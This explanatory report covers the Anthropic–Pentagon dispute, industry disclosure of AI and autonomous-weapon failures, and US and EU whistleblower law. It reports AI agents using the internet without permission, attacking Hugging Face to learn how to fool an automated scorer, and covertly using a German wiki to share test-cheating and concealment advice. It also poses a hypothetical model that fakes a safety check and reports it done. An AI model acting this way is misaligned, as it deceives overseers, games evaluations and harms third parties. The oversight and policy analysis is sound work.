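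On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

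### What rival companies and their staff did

Google had moved closer to military work a year before the dispute. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025. Its executives said that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Five months later, Google signed its own Pentagon agreement.

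The timing doesn't prove that Google dropped the pledge to win the contract. But the change made it harder for staff to object to a weapons project, because an engineer who did so in 2026 was disagreeing with company policy and could no longer cite the company's own rule, as they could have in 2024. Outsiders also lost a promise they could check the company's behavior against.

As Hegseth's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to stand together and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. By February 27, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed, and more kept signing. Some signers chose to keep their names from the public.

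The letter argued that the Pentagon could play the companies off against each other only while employees didn't know where their counterparts stood. "Pacing the Frontier" tried to solve the same common knowledge problem a few months later, but the February letter was riskier to sign because it opposed a demand from a customer the employers wanted to keep. The risk at OpenAI was smaller than it might seem, since Sam Altman had said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits.

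The companies did not act together. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply AI for classified work. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Altman later admitted that the announcement had looked opportunistic, and the company revised the terms on surveillance. Google joined the agreements on classified networks that the Pentagon announced in May.

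In a message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. A news site then published the message, and he apologized for its tone. Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March and said publicly that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had deserved more deliberation.

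### Have other suppliers gone quiet?

People in the industry said they were afraid, but no one has published a count of what suppliers said about autonomous weapons before and after February 2026, which would be the most direct evidence. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among those best placed to understand how AI could cause a catastrophe. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Anthropic argued the principles at stake affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

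These predictions of silence came from people who were speaking at the time, all of whom wanted Anthropic to win or the rules to change. The associations did show one way companies adapt, since a contractor can object through its association instead of challenging its main customer in its own name. But an association has to find a position that suits all its members, and in court these associations argued about legal uncertainty and the cost of rebuilding products, not about whether AI can safely choose targets.

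Later events suggest that staff were not silent about AI risk in general. In July, hundreds of employees of OpenAI and Google, which both sold to the Pentagon, signed "Pacing the Frontier", but that letter was not about military uses. Staff may have learned that they can safely discuss extinction but not weapons, or they may have been more worried about AI that improves itself. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether people who had signed the February letter later declined to speak about military uses, and why.

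Some suppliers have spoken about limits on autonomy without any visible penalty, but they could expect their opinions to help sales. Brandon Tseng, a cofounder of the drone company Shield AI, said in 2024 that nobody in Congress wanted fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the decision to kill. His view was in line with Pentagon policy at the time, which required appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues openly for more autonomy, and his company uses its enthusiasm for defense work in recruiting.

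Anthropic lost military business because of its opinion but gained customers elsewhere. The day after Hegseth's announcement, Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The company was still able to list its shares in November because most of its income comes from businesses and consumers. A company that makes three-quarters of its sales to the government could not have replaced those sales with app subscriptions.

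Under the appeals court's reasoning, a company that accepts every lawful use may still campaign for regulation. But if it says its model is too unreliable for autonomous weapons and then supplies it for them, customers will ask whether it means the warning, and victims' lawyers may later quote it. The company's own lawyers might well advise it to stop giving the warning.

Suppliers may also become more careful about what they say in private. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael cited the question as evidence that the company was a threat. The executive had not published anything or, as far as the court record shows, tried to stop the operation. Engineers at other suppliers now have a reason not to ask how the military used their software.

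## What does the silence cost public oversight?

Outsiders can't investigate a failure until they hear about it. In 2025 and 2026, they learned about several failures of AI and autonomous systems days or weeks after insiders did, often from victims, independent researchers or leaks. None of these failures killed anyone, but the public might learn about a more dangerous one in the same way.

### How the Hugging Face attack became public

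OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during the test described earlier. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents | That team |
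| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage | The leaders of the response, who don't realize how much the agents are communicating |
| July 8–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI |
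| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside groups publish detailed reports | The public |

OpenAI came forward quickly, about a day after it made the connection. Before that, its leaders did not know they had anything to disclose. On July 17, the company even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

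A law that protects whistleblowers could have done little during the attack itself, because people can't report what they don't know. But in late May, six weeks before the attack, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents break two of the rules they later broke on a much larger scale. OpenAI says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that it is still reviewing why they didn't. The team may have missed the significance of what it saw, or may have told someone else who missed it. If OpenAI had been required to report such events to an outside evaluator, the evaluator would have had a chance to notice.

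The details came out slowly. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI staff described the agents' message board at a security conference on August 5, and the company published a 37-page report three weeks later. The two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the reasoning the agents wrote down.

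Outside analysis by METR and Redwood changed the public account of why the attack happened. OpenAI (2026) had written in July that its models attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. The two groups found that the models could already produce the answers, and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This finding is more worrying for anyone who relies on test scores to judge whether a model is safe. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13, which left out the warning signs in May.

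### The incidents OpenAI did not announce

On September 4, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) revealed that, starting in May, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for programmers and used it to swap advice on cheating in tests and hiding what they were doing. A small group of researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale, found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized AI activity.

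This time, OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier, two people told Reuters. Four said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's internal investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation and said the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

On July 28, OpenAI said that it had so far found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That may well have been true, since the agents on the wiki did not break into a company. But nobody could have guessed from it that the wiki episode had happened.

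Two Democratic members of the House, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that, according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. Ryan and Casar could only ask, but European law requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The European Commission did receive a report about the wiki, although it would not say when.

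OpenAI argued that the wiki episode resembled misbehavior it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for what to report. This is fair, since models misbehave often during training and few people would read an announcement about every case. But these agents had altered somebody else's website thousands of times, and its moderator, who had begun deleting their pages in June, had more right than most people to know where they came from.

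On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) covered the reports as new disclosures in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which cases to publish. Later that month, the press reported incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. Koch and two co-authors list these incidents in an opinion article and quote Sam Altman on the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

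The attack and the wiki episode both left traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face could detect an intruder, and anyone could read the wiki. If a model sabotaged safety research inside its own company, or gave a false assessment to an analyst on a classified network, only insiders could see the evidence. The number of publicly known incidents is therefore a poor guide to how many have occurred.

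### Two boat accidents and an Army memo

On June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned Navy vessel out of a California harbor when the vessel's engine started and the vessel capsized the boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reported the accident about a week later, using unnamed sources. A Navy spokesperson then confirmed the accident and blamed an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

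In July, during another test off California, one autonomous boat stalled and a second hit it and jumped over its deck. The public found out on August 20, when Reuters reported the accident, citing videos it had obtained and a dozen people familiar with the program. One of those people said that software failures and human error had contributed to both accidents. The Pentagon had also paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of the control software. The Navy and the makers of the two boats declined to comment on the accidents.

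In a LinkedIn post in April, the Navy office that buys these boats called a successful demonstration of the control software "a major step forward". The public learned about the collision from a leak, so anyone who relied on official announcements would have thought the program was going better than it was. In July, Congress approved almost $5 billion for autonomous vessels, weeks before the collision became public. Some members may have known more than their voters because of private briefings.

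Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building a prototype of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, wrote in an internal memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Chiulli warned that an enemy was so likely to gain lasting, undetectable access that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

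According to Collins (2025) in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, the trade publication Breaking Defense revealed the memo on October 1. A day earlier, Anduril had used its website to celebrate the system's performance in an artillery exercise. Anduril dismissed the memo as "an outdated snapshot" in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). The Army's chief information officer said the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing security flaws.

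Both replies may be accurate, and the Army evidently still trusted Anduril, which it chose in June 2026 to lead work on the network's shared data (DefenseScoop, 2026). Officials say security teams now scan new software continuously, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). But outsiders can't check whether the fixes worked.

Congress's audit office, GAO, did examine the network. Its *Army Modernization* (August 2026) found that the Army lacked a detailed schedule and an estimate of the network's lifetime cost. GAO had set out to study users' needs and whether the Army could expand the network affordably and on time, so its audit does not replace a published security review.

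### What official sources cover

In theory, official reports could make such leaks unnecessary. The main ones have large gaps.

| Source | What it covers | Who receives it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon report on lethal autonomous weapons | Approval and deployment of such weapons | Congress's defense committees | Unarmed vehicles, networks, and software that only recommends targets |
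| Pentagon test office | Whether major systems work in realistic conditions | Congress, with a public version | Many prototypes; classified and other sensitive results |
| California's SB 53 | Companies' safety frameworks and the gravest incidents | The public for frameworks, a state office for incidents | Most incidents that injure nobody |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Purely military use |

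The defense authorization act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. That report would not have covered the Army's insecure network or the two boat accidents, in which no weapon was choosing a target. It would probably also omit Maven, the targeting system that uses Claude, as long as an officer formally approves each target. But an officer who approves dozens of recommendations an hour may have little real control over them.

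The Pentagon's operational test office is a better source of information about failures. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone other than the armed services would judge whether new weapons worked in realistic conditions. It reports to Congress every year and must provide an unclassified version. But an annual report is slow, and the public version leaves out much. For 2021, the office also prepared a restricted edition for results that were unclassified but sensitive.

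In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but the cut left fewer people to check the results independently just as the Pentagon was trying to buy autonomous systems faster. ARI proposes that Congress require suppliers to document an AI system's known failure modes before they can win a contract. Legislators could then compare those records with later results, although a supplier can only list the failures it has found.

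AI companies have newer duties under California, New York and Illinois laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

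The law defines such incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it clearly increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and the law did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

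European rules are stricter as written. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. European officials don't have to publish this information, so the requirement helps regulators more than voters.

Companies' internal use of AI is harder to oversee, because they often use their strongest models before anyone outside can try them. SB 53 requires developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from such use. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies which facts developers must disclose about it. The paper suggests asking how long models work without human direction and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert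 reviews. A regulator who knew that this share had fallen from 90% to 10% in a year would have a reason to ask questions before anything went wrong.

Classified use is even harder to oversee, because state officials can't inspect a secret network and the EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military purposes. The companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator in a voluntary accord with the White House, signed in September 2026, but an auditor without the right clearance could not examine what a company's model does for the military. If a model made a dangerous mistake in classified use, Congress would have to rely on the Pentagon, the supplier or an insider to report it.

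### The case for confidentiality

Some secrecy protects the public. If the Army had published Chiulli's memo the day it was written, foreign intelligence services would have learned that any authorized user could open sensitive classified information without leaving a record, and that one application on the network had 25 serious flaws in its code. The Army would then have had to fix the flaws before its enemies could exploit them.

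AI incidents pose the same problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI told that company about the flaw and at first did not name the product publicly. If OpenAI had published everything on July 20, criminals could have used the flaw against other customers before the maker could fix it. Charnock and colleagues add that details of a company's safeguards could help misaligned models as well as human attackers. Future models may read published research on how to detect their misbehavior.

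Raw results can also mislead. Engineers test a boat to find out where it fails, so a program that reports no failures may be running easy tests. On the day Reuters reported the Army memo, Palantir's shares fell more than 7%, although the company said nobody had found a vulnerability in its platform. If every failed test brings headlines and a falling share price, managers have a reason to choose tests the system will pass, and the weapon may then fail for the first time in a war.

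Officials also speak less freely when they expect their words to be published. Chiulli wrote bluntly to colleagues who could fix the network. If the memo had been meant for publication, a lawyer might have softened it, and the colleagues might have taken it less seriously. American law partly protects this candor by letting agencies withhold records of their internal deliberations for 25 years. It is hard to measure how much publicity reduces candor, because nobody can compare a cautious memo with the blunter one its author might otherwise have written.

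AI companies have another reason for caution, because disclosure meant to make AI safer could speed up the race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed it had shifted much of its computing power to automated AI research, this might push its rivals to do the same.

### What overseers could have learned in private

These arguments are strongest against publishing technical details. They are much weaker against sharing information confidentially with a regulator, a congressional committee or an outside evaluator, and they often don't justify hiding from the public that a failure occurred.

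| Fact | Who could have learned it privately | What the public could safely have learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents were using the internet without permission in May | A regulator or outside evaluator | That a test environment had failed, without the method |
| The flaw in another company's software | The software's maker | The flaw, after a repair |
| The agents' use of the German wiki | The site's moderator and regulators | Nearly everything |
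| The Navy boat accidents | Defense committees and the test office | That they happened, and whether testing had stopped |
| The flaws in the Army network | Defense committees, GAO and the test office | That the prototype had serious security problems, and later whether the Army had fixed them |

OpenAI's case for secrecy is weakest for the wiki. The agents had written their messages on a public website, so an attacker could already read them. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what had happened, but that justifies only a short delay and doesn't explain a refusal to answer members of Congress. The Navy also had little reason to hide that the July collision happened. It confirmed the June accident once reporters asked, so it presumably did not think that kind of news would help an enemy. The software fault behind the collision is more sensitive.

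The Army has the strongest case for silence. Publishing the full memo before fixing the flaws would have been reckless, and the leak may have done some harm. But the Army could have told the defense committees about the flaws at once and published a short statement after the repairs. It may have briefed some members privately, in which case the leak mainly informed everyone else.

Outsiders have already handled sensitive material of this kind. METR and Redwood studied the agents' records and published their findings. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards, then strengthened the safeguards using the weaknesses the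 testers found. Charnock and colleagues would extend this approach to internal use, giving the public summaries and sharing the sensitive details with regulators and trusted third parties.

Private oversight still has drawbacks. A senator who learns in a classified briefing that a missile-warning system fails can't tell voters why the budget should change. Officials may also soften what they tell a hostile committee, as they would for a newspaper. And a confidential report can't inform public debate. Axios counted OpenAI's July 21 announcement among the disclosures that built support for slowing AI development, and Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause its training. OpenAI might have paused anyway if it had told only a regulator, but legislators and the staff of other companies would have had one less reason to reconsider their plans.

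Private overseers also depend on insiders to tell them where to look. METR and Redwood could examine the week OpenAI chose, but an employee who knew about the warnings in May could have told them it was too short. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, employees may be less willing to volunteer such information.

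## Which disclosures does the law protect?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report certain kinds of information to certain recipients. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research organization LawAI, describes the typical whistleblower as someone who notices that an employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. People who fear an AI catastrophe often have no crime to report, as the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter complained. Whether they can warn anyone without risking their jobs then depends mostly on who employs them and whom they tell.

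In a hypothetical case, the US Army uses a California company's AI model to help judge whether a sensor has detected a missile. Before the model reports an attack, it should compare the signal with a list of planned satellite launches. In 12 of 200 tests, it skipped this step but reported completing it. The company and the Army both know this, and their continued use of the model breaks no law or contract. Four people have seen the results and think the model could help start a war: a soldier who operates the warning system, an engineer at the defense contractor that installed the model, a safety researcher at the AI company, and a researcher in its Munich office.

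The table shows the main law for each of them, with a separate row for people who work for intelligence agencies.

| Person and law | Whom the law covers | What they may report | Who may receive it | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier: 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Members of the armed forces | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, the chain of command, military investigators | An inspector general investigates; the military can correct the person's record |
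| Engineer: 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Employees of defense contractors and subcontractors | The same danger, or lawbreaking and gross mismanagement on a contract | Congress, inspectors general, GAO, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, the company's own investigators | Reinstatement and back pay; a jury trial if the agency refuses |
| California researcher: SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of "critical safety incidents" | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | A lawsuit, court orders and legal fees |
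| Munich researcher: EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff and people who help them | Violations of many EU laws, including the AI Act | A company channel or public authority; sometimes the public | Compensation and temporary court orders, under national law |
| Intelligence staff: 50 U.S.C. 3234 and related laws | Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies | Lawbreaking, mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the intelligence committees of Congress | Review inside the executive branch |

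### Soldiers and contractors

The soldier and the engineer can both report the danger itself, even if no one has broken a rule. The military law also protects any lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general, so a soldier who writes to either doesn't have to show that the danger is substantial. But the communication must be lawful, and the test results are probably secret. The soldier could give them to an inspector general with the right clearance, but not to an aide in a senator's local office.

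If the soldier's commander responds with a bad evaluation, the soldier has a year to complain to an inspector general. A board inside the military department can then correct the record and restore lost rank or pay. Courts have generally refused to let service members sue for damages under this law, so the military largely judges its own conduct.

Under section 4701, as printed in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the inspector general has 180 days to investigate the engineer's complaint, or up to 360 if the engineer agrees to an extension. The head of the agency then has 30 days to order a remedy or refuse one. If the agency refuses, or issues no order within 210 days of the complaint, the engineer can sue the company in federal court. By then the engineer may have gone seven months without a salary, but the agency, which is the company's main customer, doesn't make the final decision.

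A defense contractor may not punish an engineer for making a protected disclosure, even at a Pentagon official's request, unless the official had the authority to order the punishment and left the company no choice. An employment contract cannot waive these rights.

An engineer who raises the faked checks with an ordinary manager may have no protection under this law. Inside the company, it protects only disclosures to people responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct, and many engineers would tell their boss first. The law may not cover staff of frontier AI companies at all, because it applies to contracts and grants, and a court might not count the companies' "other transaction" agreements with the Pentagon as either.

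### How courts read "substantial and specific"

Congress used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in a 1978 law for civilian federal employees, and the best-known rulings on it involve those employees. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that too few officers were patrolling a busy parkway near Washington and that this endangered the public. The government fired her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court agreed that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, and she won her job back the following year.

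The court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. It said a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify. Sayidali and colleagues are right that courts have not made employees wait for a catastrophe before speaking. But the court's test is harder to apply to an accidental war than to traffic accidents, which are common and kill a few people at a time.

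Suppose the warning system detects 100 ambiguous signals a year, and the model fakes its check on 6% of them. If officers miss one fake in 50, and one missed fake in 1,000 leads to war, the chance of war is 100 × 0.06 × 0.02 × 0.001, or about 1 in 8,000 a year. A judge could reasonably call that improbable. Yet if the war killed 100 million people, the model would cause an average of 12,000 deaths a year, far more than an underpoliced road. The court gave no formula for weighing the likelihood of harm against its seriousness.

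The engineer would therefore do better to report the fault that starts this chain of events than to warn of the war it could lead to. "The model fakes 6% of its checks and goes into service in May" describes a specific fault and a date, whereas "This model could cause a nuclear war" is a forecast that depends on what several other people do.

Some laws protect people who report a danger even if they have not found a violation. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, cites a railroad law that protects good-faith reports of a "hazardous safety or security condition". New York's general whistleblower law covers private companies and protects reports of a substantial danger, so a researcher in a company's New York office would not need to find a violation before reporting faked checks that posed such a danger.

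### California's narrower law

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects warnings about catastrophic risk only when they come from "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The researcher in the example works on safety and probably qualifies. It is less clear whether someone who trains models or works on their security does. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading of the definition could include a substantial share of a company's employees, while a narrow one could include only part of its safety team, and a court may have to decide which applies.

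Contractors do not qualify for protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors from coverage among the changes to the bill. A contractor who worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that.

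The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
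- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An accidental war would easily kill more than 50 people, but a model that mistook a satellite launch for an attack would do none of the things on this list. The researcher could argue that a model which fakes its checks is evading its user's control, though it is unclear whether a court would agree. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the danger comes from the Army's lawful use of the model, the law may not protect the researcher for reporting it, however serious it is.

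The researcher might do better to look for a violation of SB 53, which forbids AI developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires the largest ones to follow their published safety frameworks. Any employee, covered or not, may report a violation to the government under California's general whistleblower law. If the company has assured the public that its model cannot deceive the people supervising it, the 12 tests are evidence that the assurance was misleading. If the company is publicly traded and has told investors the same thing, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects a report of suspected securities fraud.

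Employees can report a broken commitment only if the company made one. LawAI warned that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 reduces this problem by also protecting reports of danger, but most staff at a company with a vague framework still have fewer violations to report.

San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, traced the narrow wording to amendments that Senator Scott Wiener made or accepted in early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Early drafts had covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies worried that insiders would reveal proprietary information. He thought more people would use the protection unfairly if too many qualified. Wiener stressed that the law protects reports of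 practices that may be legal, which California's general law does not. He called this "a very bold new step", though aviation and rail workers have had similar protection for years.

The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers at technology companies, had supported an early draft and found the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause that much damage. This is a little unfair, because the law requires reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof. But a risk to 50 people is not enough, and a careful researcher could easily believe that a fault might kill people without being able to say whether it would kill 20 or 2,000.

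SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, although the newspaper's own comparison lists warnings before harm occurs as "not protected." Critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determine which employees are covered.

The law gives the researcher fairly strong protection against punishment by the company. According to the text on FindLaw, the researcher must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can quickly order the company to stop the retaliation, after considering whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the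 law does not spell out permanent relief or damages. The state can fine the company up to $10,000, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally, with monthly updates on the investigation and quarterly reports to directors. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify who sent a report, which is easier when fewer people are allowed to use the channel.

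### Europe since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on the same day. The EU's AI Office had opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, so for several months people could report violations but did not yet have the new protection. Four months is too little time for courts to have resolved disputes over the rules, so how judges will interpret them is still unknown.

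The Directive protects reports of violations, not reports of danger alone. But the AI Act makes some carelessness illegal by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models create. The Munich researcher could argue that a company which ignores faked safety checks is failing in that duty. The researcher needs only reasonable grounds to believe this, and the Directive also covers violations that are very likely but have not happened yet. The argument is much weaker if the company studied the problem properly and decided the remaining risk was acceptable.

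As in California, the model's military use is a problem, because the AI Act exempts military uses. The researcher would have to focus the warning on the version the company sells to non-military customers. The Act also largely exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market, so a warning about an unreleased model might not be protected.

The Directive sets a minimum, and some countries go further. Irish law protects a worker who reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, and French law covers reports of threats to the public interest. If the company had sent the researcher to Dublin rather than Munich, reporting the faked checks could be enough to qualify for protection.

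### Intelligence agencies

Section 4701 does not cover the intelligence agencies or anything a contractor's employee learns while working for them. If the engineer had found the faked checks on a contract with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, separate laws would apply, with the same danger standard but protection for disclosures to fewer recipients.

To take an "urgent concern" to Congress, a person normally goes to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible, the person may contact the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions for protecting secrets. This lets legislators hear classified facts that the person could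 not lawfully tell most people. But the person can't ask a court to decide whether the agency retaliated, because executive branch officials handle retaliation complaints.

Staff may not know about these rights. In August 2026, Wagner reported in *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions* that an inspector general had found the NSA's agreements leave out provisions the law requires. An analyst who rereads the agreement before deciding whether to speak would see the duty to keep quiet but not the exceptions to it.

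### Newspapers and outside evaluators

None of the three Americans in the example could count on whistleblower law if they gave the test results to a newspaper. The laws that cover them list officials, courts and managers as recipients, but not journalists. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

Civilian federal employees are the main American exception. The law protecting them lets them give an unclassified warning to anyone unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure, which is why Chambers could win after talking to the Post. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was removing marshals from certain flights despite a warning about hijackings. He lost his job, but the Supreme Court ruled in his favor in 2015 because only regulations, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. A civilian tester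 at the Pentagon could therefore safely tell a newspaper about an unclassified trial, but a soldier who ran the same trial could not. The tester would also lose this protection if the results were classified.

The Munich researcher has more freedom. Under the Directive, a person who has reported a violation to an authority may go public if the authority takes no appropriate action, normally within three months. They may go public without first reporting to an authority if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the violation poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or if the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem effectively. The Directive does not override laws on classified information.

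Even advocates have not asked for this much protection in the United States. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure of grave dangers, but do not recommend it to American legislators because it would be "unprecedented in the US". The Chambers and MacLean cases show that such protection has precedent for government staff, but it would be a large change for private companies, which would have to trust each employee to judge when the authorities had failed.

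The American lists of whom an employee can safely tell also leave out independent evaluators, who are often the people best able to understand a technical warning. Even if Tomek Korbak had been warning METR about a catastrophic danger before OpenAI dismissed him, SB 53 would not clearly have protected him, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

### Three proposals in Congress

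The California researcher would gain the most from a federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu planned a companion bill in the House, according to MeriTalk. The Senate bill covers "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations". The latter include failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

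This would cover the faked checks, and the researcher would not have to predict 50 casualties or show that the model had escaped control. It would also cover smaller harms. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, gives the example of an employee who reveals that a chatbot makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. Such a chatbot endangers public health but probably does not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. An employee who suffers retaliation could get their job back, with back pay and damages, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

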